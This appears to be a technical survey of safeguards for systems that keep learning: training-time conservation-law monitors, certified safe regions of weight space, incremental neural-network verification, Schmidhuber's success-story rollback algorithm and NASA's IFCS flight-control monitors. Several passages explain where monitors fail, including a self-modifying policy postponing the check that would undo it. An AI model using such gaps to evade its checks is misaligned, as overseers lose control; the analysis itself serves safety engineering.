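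Adam, a widely used optimiser, also adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version without averaging, in which every weight moves by the same amount and the sign of its gradient sets the direction. In the two-weight example, both weights rise by 0.1, to 2.1 and 0.35. The difference of squares rises from 3.9375 to 4.2875, but $|a| - |b|$ stays at 1.75. In their calculations for larger two-layer linear networks, they found no conservation laws. The softmax sums are not conserved either, because gradients such as −1, 0.5 and 0.5 sum to zero but their signs sum to 1.

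### Use as run-time checks

A monitor for plain gradient training should use the finite-step law, because the gradient-flow law would raise false alarms. For two neighbouring layers with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, one step changes the difference between their total squared weights by exactly

$$\eta^2\left(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 - \lVert g_2\rVert^2\right)$$

apart from rounding. This holds for every batch, and the training program already has the gradients. In the two-weight example, the monitor would expect 3.92765625 after the first step. If a bug updated $a$ but not $b$, the result would be 3.98765625, and the monitor would catch it.

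With Adam, a monitor can check the gradient before the optimiser uses it. The symmetry requires that $a$ times its gradient equal $b$ times its gradient, and here both products are −0.25. There seem to be no published tests of such monitors. *From Adam to Adam-Like Lagrangians* (2026) suggests finding conserved quantities for Adam and using them as diagnostics, but leaves this for future work.

Some serious errors would pass the check. If a sign error made the program move the weights up the gradient, they would become 1.9875 and 0.15, and the difference of their squares would again be exactly 3.92765625, because the learning rate appears in the law only as a square. The output would fall from 0.5 to about 0.3 instead of rising towards 1. Wrong training labels would also pass, since the laws hold for any data.

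Like constant column sums, a constant difference of squares barely constrains the network's behaviour. The weights $a \approx 10.19$ and $b = 10$ have the same difference of squares as the starting weights, but the network then multiplies its input by about 102 instead of 0.5. The weights $a = 4$ and $b = 0.125$ give the same output as the starting weights, although their difference of squares is about 15.98. A guarantee about behaviour has to bound the network's outputs directly, for every set of weights that training might reach.

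## Regions of weight space certified as safe

A designer can choose a region of weight space, prove that every network in it behaves acceptably, and then prevent training from moving the weights outside it. The designer does not have to list in advance the weights that training will reach, which is impossible when the data is unknown. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) call such a region a locally invariant domain in *Provably Safe Model Updates*.

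Write $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ for the penalty that a network with weights $\theta$ receives on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. In their experiments, the average penalty is one minus the accuracy. A locally invariant domain $T$ is a connected region that contains the current weights and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \text{ in } T.$$

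The average is over a stated distribution of inputs, and $\delta$ is the highest average penalty the designer will accept. If a correction after each update returns the weights to $T$, then "the weights are in $T$" is an inductive invariant, and it implies acceptable behaviour.

The definition doesn't depend on the new training data, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary supplies the data. A guarantee in advance also has practical uses. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has outlined a route for planned updates to medical models, provided the maker can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

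A domain containing only the current weights is valid but useless, because it allows no learning. It is hard to find a large domain that one can still prove safe.

### A box around two weights

Suppose a network has two weights and must give a positive output on the input (1, 2). The output is $\theta_1 \cdot 1 + \theta_2 \cdot 2$, which is 0.5 at the current weights, (1, −0.25). Now let each weight move by up to $r$ in either direction. The output is lowest when both weights are at the bottom of their ranges:

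$$(1 - r) + 2(-0.25 - r) = 0.5 - 3r$$

The box is therefore safe if $r$ is less than 1/6. With $r = 0.15$, $\theta_1$ lies between 0.85 and 1.15, $\theta_2$ lies between −0.4 and −0.1, and the output is at least 0.05.

Suppose the next training step proposes the weights (0.7, −0.2). Projection moves a proposal to the nearest point in the region. For a box, it moves each out-of-range weight to the nearer end of its range, so the network gets (0.85, −0.2). But the proposal was already safe, with an output of 0.3, so projection discarded part of the training update for no gain in safety. This can happen because the box covers only a small part of the full set of safe weights, which is everything on one side of the line $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 = 0$.

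A box of another shape would have allowed the proposal. If $\theta_1$ can move by 0.3 and $\theta_2$ by only 0.09, the lowest output is 0.02, and (0.7, −0.2) is just inside. The best shape depends on where later training would move the weights, which the designer usually doesn't know when choosing the box.

### Interval bounds over weights

For a network with several layers, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation. Researchers have mostly used this technique to study small changes to a network's input, but here the input is fixed and the weights vary. The method replaces each weight with its range and computes the lowest and highest value each unit could take. In the example, the first term lies in [0.85, 1.15] and the second in [−0.8, −0.2], so the output lies in [0.05, 0.95]. In a deeper network, these ranges become the inputs of the next layer. An activation function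 that never decreases, such as ReLU, can be applied to both ends of a range.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The last step compares the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible scores of the others. If the right class's score is still higher, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass is a certified minimum accuracy on that set. The whole procedure takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

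The true minimum is often higher, partly because interval calculations treat values that depend on the same hidden unit as if they varied independently. Suppose a hidden unit's value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the right class scores 2 times that value, and the wrong class scores 1.8 times it. The right class always scores higher, by at least 0.18. But the interval calculation compares the right class's lowest score, 1.8, with the wrong class's highest, 1.98, so it fails to certify the example.

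The calculation also uses the worst weights for each example separately. Suppose a network computes $0.5 + wx$, with $w$ anywhere between −1 and 1, and its output should be positive for both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. The network gets each input wrong for some values of $w$, but no value makes it get both wrong, so the accuracy never drops below 50%. The certified minimum is still 0%, because the calculation counts both inputs as wrong.

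These gaps grow as networks become deeper and wider. A range in an early layer widens the ranges in every later layer, so the early weights use up most of the allowed uncertainty. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep network may have almost no freedom to change. The method applies to networks of any size, but in a large one it may amount to retraining only the last few layers.

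### Enlarging the box

To find a large box, they start from the current weights and adjust the ends of the ranges, $\alpha$, by gradient steps. The quantity they work with is

$$L(\alpha, \lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\left(\delta - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_{\text{IBP}}\big(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i\big)\right).$$

Here $|T(\alpha)|$ is the size of the box and $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst penalty that the interval bounds allow on an example. The search alternates between changing the box to increase $L$ and changing $\lambda$, which can't be negative, to decrease it. When the box breaks the limit, $\lambda$ rises until shrinking the box increases $L$ more than growing it would.

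Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The result may slightly violate the limit, so a separate final step computes the certificate using ordinary accuracy.

A box's size was a poor guide to how much room it left for learning the next task. In one run the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that left the most room appeared early. Later growth mainly widened the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that affected it more had tiny ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes as the box grows and certify each one. During later training they project the weights onto the nearest box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

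### Four experiments

| Experiment | What could change | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | All layers of a small convolutional network | Accuracy on earlier pairs of handwritten digits |
| Split-CIFAR10 | The classifier on top of a ResNet18 image network | Accuracy on earlier pairs of object classes |
| Hate speech | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | Balanced accuracy on the Jigsaw comments |
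| Multilingual sentiment | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | Balanced accuracy on English text |

In both image experiments, the network learns five tasks one after another. Each experiment has three versions. In the easiest, the network is given the task each image belongs to at test time. In the domain version it isn't, but it only has to sort images into two categories, such as odd and even digits. In the class version it must distinguish between all the classes seen so far.

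On Split-MNIST, over 100 runs, every method for avoiding forgetting did well when the network was given the task's identity. In the domain version, the certified method had competitive average accuracy and kept higher accuracy on the first task than the other methods. It was also competitive in the class version, where accuracy fell for all methods as tasks accumulated.

In a closer test of the class version, an ordinary box let the network reach only 20% accuracy on the second task after it had learned the first. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task, and enlarging the box only for the other weights, raised this to 39%. When the designers had a few examples from the second task in advance, they could reserve room for the weights that task would need, and accuracy reached 73%, although it varied a lot between runs. A system that trains on whatever its users supply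 does not have such examples in advance.

Stored examples from earlier tasks also help. If learning falls short of a target, the program can use 200 stored examples per task to compute a new box around the current weights. In the class version, this beat A-GEM, an established method that also reuses old data, when the store was largest, at 15,000 examples. However, the original certificate no longer applies after the new box is computed, and the new certificate relies on a small sample.

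For Split-CIFAR10, the whole network was trained on the first task, and only the classifier was trained after that. The paper describes the classifier as a single linear layer in one place and as a small multi-layer network in another. In the domain version, the method was consistently more accurate than its rivals, but its certified minimum accuracy was below the accuracy they achieved in practice. This is to be expected, because the certified minimum applies even to the worst network in the box, while the rivals' figures are for networks that training produced.

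The hate-speech experiment used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a passage, from five language models. A linear layer first learned to recognise hate speech in the Jigsaw comments, then trained on one of five other collections, such as Twitter posts or messages containing emoji. The sentiment experiment started with English reviews and moved to other languages. In both experiments, the certificates guaranteed a substantial part of the original accuracy, sometimes with slightly worse performance on the new task.

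Freezing the language model makes the mathematics far easier. In a single linear layer, each class has its own weights, so the interval bounds are exact for each example. The bound over all examples is loose only because it allows each example to have different worst-case weights. The results are good evidence that the last layer can be certified, but they give little reason to expect useful certificates for the language model itself.

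The comparisons with uncertified training are also weak. The hate-speech baseline always uses M2-BERT embeddings, and the sentiment baseline always uses Voyage-3 embeddings. If a certified layer on top of OpenAI's embeddings does better than the baseline, the embeddings may be the reason.

### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, a method that gives every weight a centre and a radius, which together define a box in weight space. It trains the centres on a task, then shrinks the radii until there are enough examples that every network in the box classifies correctly. The box for each new task must lie inside the previous one.

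The designer chooses how much accuracy to protect. In one run, the network reached 95.3% on the first task and the protected fraction was 95%, so accuracy on that task could never fall below about 90.5%. These are the average accuracies on Split-MNIST after all five tasks:

| Version | Plain training | InterContiNet | Best rival without a guarantee | All tasks learned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
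| Task known | 96.3% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Domain | 64.6% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| Class | 19.0% | 40.7% | 49.4% | 98.5% |

The guarantees were much weaker on harder images. For CIFAR-10, Wołczyk and colleagues set the guarantee at 10% of the original accuracy, which has almost no value because guessing between two classes is right half the time. The box still limited forgetting in practice, but other methods can do that too.

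InterContiNet's method for finding boxes is also delicate. The step size for the radii ranged from 1,000 in one experiment to $10^{-20}$ in another, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute to loose interval bounds. In their own tests, InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, leaving little room for new tasks. On two Split-MNIST tasks, InterContiNet took 52 seconds to find a region and the newer method took 13. Including training, InterContiNet took 70 seconds and the newer method 43, compared with 16 for plain training. The designers of the newer method ran this comparison and chose InterContiNet's settings, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

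### What the certificate supports

A certificate computed from examples applies only to those examples, but the definition of a locally invariant domain concerns the whole distribution they came from. A box can be safe for one input and unsafe for another. In the two-weight example, suppose the output must also be positive on the input (−1, −5). The output is 0.25 at the current weights, but it falls to −0.65 for some weights in the box with $r = 0.15$.

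Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a margin. With $N$ independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1 - \beta$,

$$\text{true minimum accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{certified accuracy on the examples} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a certified 90% supports a claim of 86.1%. For the 200 examples per task drawn from a store, the margin is 8.7 points.

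The inequality requires a box that does not depend on the examples. Once the box is fixed, each example either passes for every network in it or fails for at least one, so a random sample of examples is enough to estimate the share that pass. A single fresh sample then covers every network in the box, including those that training hasn't reached yet. Separate acceptance tests would have to divide the allowance for error among the updates.

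This argument fails if the search used the same examples to choose the box. The search stretches the box until just enough of those examples still pass, and other examples may fail more often. The paper's discussion of the margin assumes examples held out from training, but its published algorithm trains the weights and computes the box on the same dataset. Holding examples out of training would not be enough if the search then used them to shape the box. The certificate is therefore a valid proof about the examples used, but the finite-sample bound does not extend it to new inputs. Wołczyk and colleagues list the same limitation for InterContiNet, whose guarantees they compute on the training set.

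The designer can repair this by certifying the chosen box once more on examples that neither the training nor the search has used. With ten saved boxes to certify, dividing the 5% chance of error equally among them raises the margin for 1,000 examples only from 3.9 to 5.1 points.

Even a sound certificate guarantees only average accuracy. If a box guarantees 90% accuracy on Jigsaw comments, a later network could misclassify every comment of a kind that makes up less than a tenth of the collection. It could also fail on kinds of text that the collection doesn't contain. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the publisher of a language model could let customers fine-tune it while guaranteeing that it stays aligned, but their experiments measure only classification accuracy. To use the method for alignment, the publisher would need a measurable definition of the behaviour to preserve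 and much tighter bounds.

### Verifying again after every update

One could instead put no limits on the weights and verify the network again after each change. This avoids rejecting safe changes just because they fall outside the certified box, but verification is slow. IVAN, the tool presented in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), speeds this up by reusing the previous proof.

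IVAN works with complete verifiers, which either prove a property for every input in a given region or find a counterexample. A typical property is that no small change to the pixels of a particular image alters the network's answer. The verifier first bounds the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the property, it picks a ReLU unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit passes its input on and one where it outputs zero. Each case is easier to bound, and the verifier keeps splitting until every case is settled. The splits form a tree, with the settled cases at its leaves.

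Much the same splits usually work after a small change to the weights, so IVAN starts from the old tree and first removes splits that contributed little. In a small example, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the leaves of the old tree takes five, or three after removing the poor splits. IVAN recomputes the bounds with the new weights, so an unsuitable old tree wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

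Ugare and colleagues tested updates that store the weights less precisely, in 16 or 8 bits, and updates that add random noise to every weight. The table gives the speed-up from reusing the proof instead of starting from scratch, so a number below 1 means reuse was slower.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
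| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

In the best case, IVAN cut verification time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a speed-up of 43 times. The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. These gains are useful for a device that receives an update every few weeks, but they don't make it practical to verify a language model after every gradient step, because the networks tested are tiny by comparison and each proof covers only one property, often around one image.

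*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces Olive, a tool that first examines the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. Olive clearly outperforms earlier tools when the updated network violates the property, and matches IVAN when the property holds. It therefore suits a system that must quickly reject many bad updates. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times from storing combinations of ReLU states that cannot occur. These are reused only for narrower questions about the same network, so the method does not carry over to changed weights.

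Ugare and colleagues also prove that if only the last layer changes, and the change is small enough, the old tree still proves the property without further splitting. The allowed size of the change is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, divided by a bound on how strongly the last layer's weights can affect the result. In the two-weight example, the margin is 0.5 and the input (1, 2) has length $\sqrt{5}$, so the weights can move about 0.22 in any direction. These weights form a disc-shaped locally invariant domain. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify their boxes on a sample of inputs, whereas IVAN's version of the result covers every input that the old proof covered.

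A system could rely on a certified region for most updates and run the verifier again only when a proposed update falls outside it. Wei and Liu (2021) describe a scheme of this kind in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. They verify a network with a range for each weight, reuse the result while every weight stays within its range, and build new ranges when a weight leaves. Wider ranges need rebuilding less often but give looser bounds, which may be too loose to prove the property.

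In the two-weight example, such a system would compute the output for the proposal (0.7, −0.2), find that it is positive (0.3), and accept the proposal instead of moving it to the edge of the box. The lowest output around the new weights is $0.3 - 3r$, so the next box must have $r$ below 0.1.

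## A learning system that undoes changes which stop paying off

Certified regions and verifiers stop a bad update before the network uses it, but they only work for properties that someone can prove. The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets a system change itself, then undoes the change if reward has not come in faster since. It needs no proof and no model of the environment. However, *Goedel Machines* notes that the algorithm measures usefulness empirically and does not necessarily favour provably optimal changes.

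In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and occasionally receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the set of adjustable numbers that determine what it does next. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994), the policy is a table of probabilities. Each cell of a small program has a probability for every instruction it might hold, such as "add" or "jump". Two special instructions raise or lower these probabilities. Their own probabilities are in the same table, so the system can change how often it modifies itself and which modifications it tends to make.

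Before each change, the system saves the old probabilities on a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed. In the version described in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997), the algorithm ends each check by recording the time and the total reward so far. All changes made before the next check share that record, so the algorithm keeps or undoes them together.

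Suppose the system has earned 20 points by time 100. It changed itself at time 40, when its total was 5, and at time 80, when its total was 17. It made both changes just after a check.

| Starting point | Points since then | Steps since then | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the system's life | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Change at time 40 | 15 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Change at time 80 | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |

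Each rate must be higher than the one above it. The last rate is not, so the algorithm restores the probabilities saved at time 80 and deletes that record. It then checks the remaining rates and stops because 0.25 is higher than 0.20, so the change at time 40 stays. The algorithm always undoes the newest changes first. Undoing the change at time 40 while keeping the one at time 80 could produce a policy that the system had never run.

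### What each check guarantees

Let $R(t)$ be the total reward by time $t$, and let $q(a,b)$ be the average reward per step between times $a$ and $b$:

$$q(a,b) = \frac{R(b)-R(a)}{b-a}$$

If the surviving records date from times $t_1$ to $t_k$, a check at time $t$ guarantees the success-story criterion:

$$q(0,t) < q(t_1,t) < \dots < q(t_k,t)$$

The algorithm compares only the two most recent records, so it takes a proof to show that the whole ordering holds. The proof uses the fact that the rate over a period is a weighted average of the rates over its parts. The rate since a change is therefore higher than the rate since the previous change exactly when it is higher than the rate between the two changes. In the example, the system earned 12 points in the 40 steps between the changes, or 0.30 per step. The later change fails because the rate since then is only 0.15.

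We first show by induction that the rates between neighbouring records always rise:

$$q(0,t_1) < q(t_1,t_2) < \dots < q(t_k,t)$$

If there are no records, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the record for $t_k$ dates from the end of an earlier check, and the records below it have not changed since. All the inequalities except the last held at that check, and they still hold because they depend only on the past. The current check establishes the last inequality.

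The rate since any $t_i$ is an average over periods that all had higher rates than the period just before $t_i$. It is therefore higher than the rate in that earlier period, and so also higher than the rate since the previous record, as the criterion requires.

This holds in any environment, but it concerns past rewards. Suppose the system earns nothing after time 100. The change at time 40 survives as long as $15/(t-40)$, the reward rate since that change, is greater than 0.125, the rate before it. This is true until time 160, so the algorithm can keep the change through almost 60 steps without any reward. The more reward the system has earned since a change, the longer the algorithm can take to undo it.

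The check also does not prevent harm that occurs before it runs. It measures only reward, so a change that breaks a safety rule and raises the reward will pass. A system that never changes itself also satisfies the criterion, because it has nothing to undo.

### Luck and causation

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of earning a point at each step, and earned exactly 0.2 points per step before its latest change. The system checks the change 20 steps later and keeps it only if the system has earned at least 5 points since making it. A change with no effect has a 37% chance of being kept. A change that raises the chance of a point to 25% still has a 41% chance of being undone, and one that lowers it to 15% has a 17% chance of being kept.

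Later checks use more data, which helps, but the comparison period before the change never gets longer. If the system happened to earn only 0.15 points per step in that period, a change that does nothing will probably survive indefinitely, because the rate after it will settle at 0.2.

Schmidhuber accepts that the system never has proof that a change caused the improvement. It generalises from a single experience, and he argues that it has no alternative without prior knowledge of the environment. If a harmful change survives, he expects that later, better changes have usually made up for it. The system can also still reverse the harmful change by modifying itself again.

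The algorithm cannot distinguish such a case from real progress. Suppose the system makes two changes with no check between them. After the first, at time 40, its rate falls from 0.125 to 0.025. After the second, at time 80, it rises to 0.7, so the total at time 100 is again 20. The rate since time 40 is 0.25, so both changes survive. The first change may have helped the second succeed, which the algorithm is meant to reward, or it may have been harmful.

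A fresh trial would give better evidence. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), which studies agents that edit their own weights, adds a confirming run on 256 tasks a night. With repeated trials, a system can also control the rate of false acceptances, which the success-story algorithm does not attempt.

### Changing tasks and irreversible actions

If the task becomes harder, reward falls, and the algorithm may undo changes that did not cause the fall. Schmidhuber replies that the system can't determine whether the environment or its own behaviour was the cause. He expects it to undo changes, newest first, until the remaining policy contains what is useful for both the old task and the new one. This seems optimistic, because the order depends on a change's age, not its relevance, so the algorithm will undo a recently learned general skill before an older narrow trick. If the task instead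 becomes easier, the algorithm will tend to keep even useless changes.

An informal re-implementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, shows the difficulty on a small scale. An agent in a 5 × 5 maze had to find a goal that moved to a new corner for each of four tasks. The strict criterion emptied the stack whenever the task changed, so the program had to give every change at least 200 steps before testing it. With this minimum, the agent reached the goal in 83% of the late attempts at each task over ten runs, compared with 70% without the algorithm and 100% when each task started with a new random policy. This shows that a policy saved by rollback can be worse than a fresh start, but it is weak evidence about the 1997 system because the maze is easy to relearn and the learning method differs from the original.

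As with any rollback, effects outside the system remain. Suppose the change at time 80 led a robot to break its arm, and it received no reward after time 100. By time 160, the algorithm would undo both that change and the one at time 40, which had nothing to do with the accident. Schmidhuber acknowledges that life is "one-way", and suggests that the system may learn strategies for counteracting some indirect effects and keep those that increase its reward. But no strategy helps if the damage is permanent, and nothing trains the system to counteract harm that its reward doesn't measure.

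### Experiments with mazes and functions

The 1997 paper's first experiment tested Levin search, without the success-story algorithm, in a maze with 952 free squares. Levin search tries out programs and gives more running time to the more probable ones. The agent could sense only whether the squares ahead and to the sides were blocked. Levin search found a shortest path after about 97 million steps. Random search and two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did not succeed within a billion steps. A third version of Q-learning, which was given its exact position, needed only about 695,000 steps.

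The second experiment is better evidence, because it compares the same learner with and without rollback. The learner had to find goals in a 23 × 23 maze, at first four of them and eventually seven. Whenever a program reached a goal, the learner raised the probabilities of that program's instructions. It either carried these probabilities over when a new goal was added or reset them. The table gives the total number of steps in a simulation, with the best learning rate for each method:

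| | Probabilities reset | Probabilities carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Without the success-story algorithm | 1,670,000 | 1,820,000 |
| With the success-story algorithm | 1,050,000 | 873,000 |

Carrying over what the learner knew was clearly better than discarding it when rollback was used, but slightly worse without rollback. Schmidhuber and colleagues trace one of the gains to the fifth goal. After the learner found that goal, its policy was so closely fitted to the shortest solution that reaching the sixth would have required large changes. The algorithm undid some of the fitting before the learner found the sixth goal. When the learner carried its probabilities over, 63 changes were still in force at the end with rollback, compared with 996 without it.

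Rollback also made the choice of learning rate less critical. Every rate tested with rollback solved all the tasks within 100 million steps, while only small rates worked for a learner that carried its probabilities over without rollback. The paper's text understates one result. It gives a speed-up of 13% to 26% when the learner first meets each set of goals, but the paper's table shows a fall from 192,000 steps to 85,000 for the third set, a speed-up of 126%.

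Only the third experiment used a policy that modifies itself. The system learned a series of functions, from $x + y$ to $(x+y-z)^8$, and could compute the last almost perfectly after about 100 million trials. Random search would need about $10^{17}$ trials. The system soon made self-modification much more frequent, then reduced it when there was little left to learn. It kept about 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications. The experiment did not include a run without the success-story algorithm, so we cannot tell how much the algorithm contributed. The gradual increase in difficulty may explain much of the success.

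The other tests similarly show that the system learned, but not that rollback was necessary. In a 9 × 6 grid, Schmidhuber's 1994 system took an average of 12,637 time steps to reach the goal with self-modification switched off. With it on, the average had fallen to 79.7 by the end. The largest environment measured 600 × 500 pixels and contained two agents that had to find keys and open doors for each other. Their average time to reach the goal fell by a factor of 60 over four simulations. Several versions of Q-learning could not solve this task.

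### When the policy can delay the check

Reward may arrive long after the change that made it possible, and two changes may help only in combination. Schmidhuber therefore let the policy influence when checks take place. In the 1994 version, no check runs during a sequence of self-modifications, and the system ends the sequence with a special instruction. The probability of that instruction never falls below a small minimum, 0.001 in the experiments, so the system selects it within 1,000 instructions on average. The rates include the waiting time, so needless delay lowers the rate measured for a change.

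In the 1997 version, the check also waits for a certain number of non-zero rewards, and the system cannot modify itself in the meantime. The earlier argument for a finite delay no longer works, because a minimum probability guarantees that the system will eventually select an instruction, but not that it will receive a reward. A change that stops all reward postpones the check that would undo it. This could happen in the function-learning experiment, where wrong answers earned zero reward. The system would have to reach a right answer by chance before the check could run.

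Waiting for a reward before each check also makes changes look better than they are. In the earlier example, a change with no effect had a 37% chance of passing a check after 20 steps. If the check instead comes immediately after the first reward, the change passes if that reward arrives within four steps, and the chance of that is 59%. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) claims that the system automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The system can extend its evaluations, but its criterion includes no measure of reliability, and the 1997 experiments did not test the claim.

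A protected checker performs the comparison, and no instruction lets the system write to the stack, so the policy cannot falsify the recorded times and rewards or skip the comparison once a check begins. But the policy can influence how long a bad change stays in force before a check begins. A timer outside the policy could limit this delay by forcing a check after, say, 10,000 steps, whether or not any reward had arrived. The algorithm would then undo some good changes whose reward takes longer than that.

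## Flight and robot controllers that keep learning in operation

The success-story algorithm undoes a change only after the reward has fallen, which is too late if the system is flying an aircraft. NASA faced this problem in its Intelligent Flight Control System, where neural networks kept learning while a pilot flew the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. NASA wanted a control system that could adapt to damage without identifying what had broken. The networks' weights could change 80 times a second, too often for anyone to test each new set before it took effect. The engineers therefore limited what the networks could do to the aircraft and kept a conventional control system ready to take over.

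### What the networks adjusted

The first generation, Gen 1, estimated how the aircraft was responding to the air, including how strongly it pitched when a tail surface moved. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues) describes two networks. One was trained before the flight and supplied the standard values. The other learned during the flight how far the measured values differed from these, and the controller used both.

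Gen 2, which flew in 2006, corrected the commands directly. A reference model defines how the aircraft should respond to the stick, and a conventional controller computes the commands that should produce this response. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added a correction when the aircraft responded differently. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the correction $U$ and the learning rule as

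$$U = W^\top B, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -G\,\big(Z B + L\,|Z|\,W\big).$$

Here $W$ is the list of weights and $B$ is the list of inputs, such as the angle of attack and the commands in the other axes. The learning signal $Z$ comes from the difference between the actual and desired response. $G$ sets the learning speed, and the term with $L$ pulls the weights towards zero.

That last term gives the rule a simple invariant. If an input never exceeds $b$ in size, a weight for that input that starts between $-b/L$ and $b/L$ stays there. Beyond that range, the pull towards zero is stronger than the other term, so the weight shrinks in size whatever the error is. With $b = 2$ and $L = 0.5$, the weight stays between −4 and 4. In a program that takes steps of 0.0125 seconds, the invariant also requires $0.0125\,GL|Z| \le 1$, because a larger step could overshoot. The engineers also set fixed limits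 on the weights.

Neither a bound on the weights nor checks before flight could establish that the aircraft flies well. The engineers tested the software in simulators and with the real flight computers, but the weights in the air depend on the failure and on how the pilot moves the stick. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, compared the weights after two pilots had flown the same task with the same failures. The pilots' flying had led to different weights, which caused an abnormal roll response in two of one pilot's three tests.

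### Limiting the network's output

The networks ran on a single research computer, while the aircraft had four redundant channels of flight control computers. The engineers worried most about a hardover, a command that rapidly moves a control surface a long way and holds it there. Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that they put the safety monitors in the flight control computers. The monitors acted as a protected checker, since nothing the networks learned could alter them.

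One monitor returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws if the aircraft left a permitted range, such as an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees or an altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. This protection was inadequate in two simulated hardovers. In one, which pitched the nose up, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In the other, a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not disengage the network.

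The engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which watches the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It works as follows:

- A window surrounds the current command. Inside it, the command can change as fast as the network likes.
- The window moves to follow the command, but only slowly. It can therefore follow the large, gradual correction that a damaged aircraft needs.
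- If the command reaches the edge, the limiter holds it there and tells the network to stop learning.
- If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the system disengages the network.
- A command outside a wider fixed range disengages it immediately.

With this limiter, the acceleration in the simulated hardovers peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulation, the predicted load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80% with it.

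The limiter's settings depended on the type and size of the failure. In pitch, the window could initially move by only 1 degree per second squared each second. After the engineers locked a tail surface in its normal position, the limit rose to 50 for three seconds and then to 90. They could choose these settings because they knew what the failure was. After real damage, the system would first have to identify the failure, and the networks were supposed to make that unnecessary.

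Even with the limiter, unusual combinations of control surfaces could overload part of the airframe. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that a program for predicting these loads needed more memory than the flight control processor had. The team therefore flew only manoeuvres with a predicted load of at most 70% of the design limit, and monitored the loads from the ground. The actual loads mostly stayed below 70%, but reached 84% on the ailerons.

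### What happened in flight

The engineers simulated two kinds of damage. They made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings ahead of the main wings, responded to the angle of attack. They also locked the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces. With one stabilator locked, moving the stick to pitch the aircraft produces half the expected pitching force and makes the aircraft roll.

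Pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best, 10 is worst and anything below 4 is good. These are their ratings for holding a precise position in formation with the left stabilator locked:

| Position of the locked surface | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
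| 2 degrees from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

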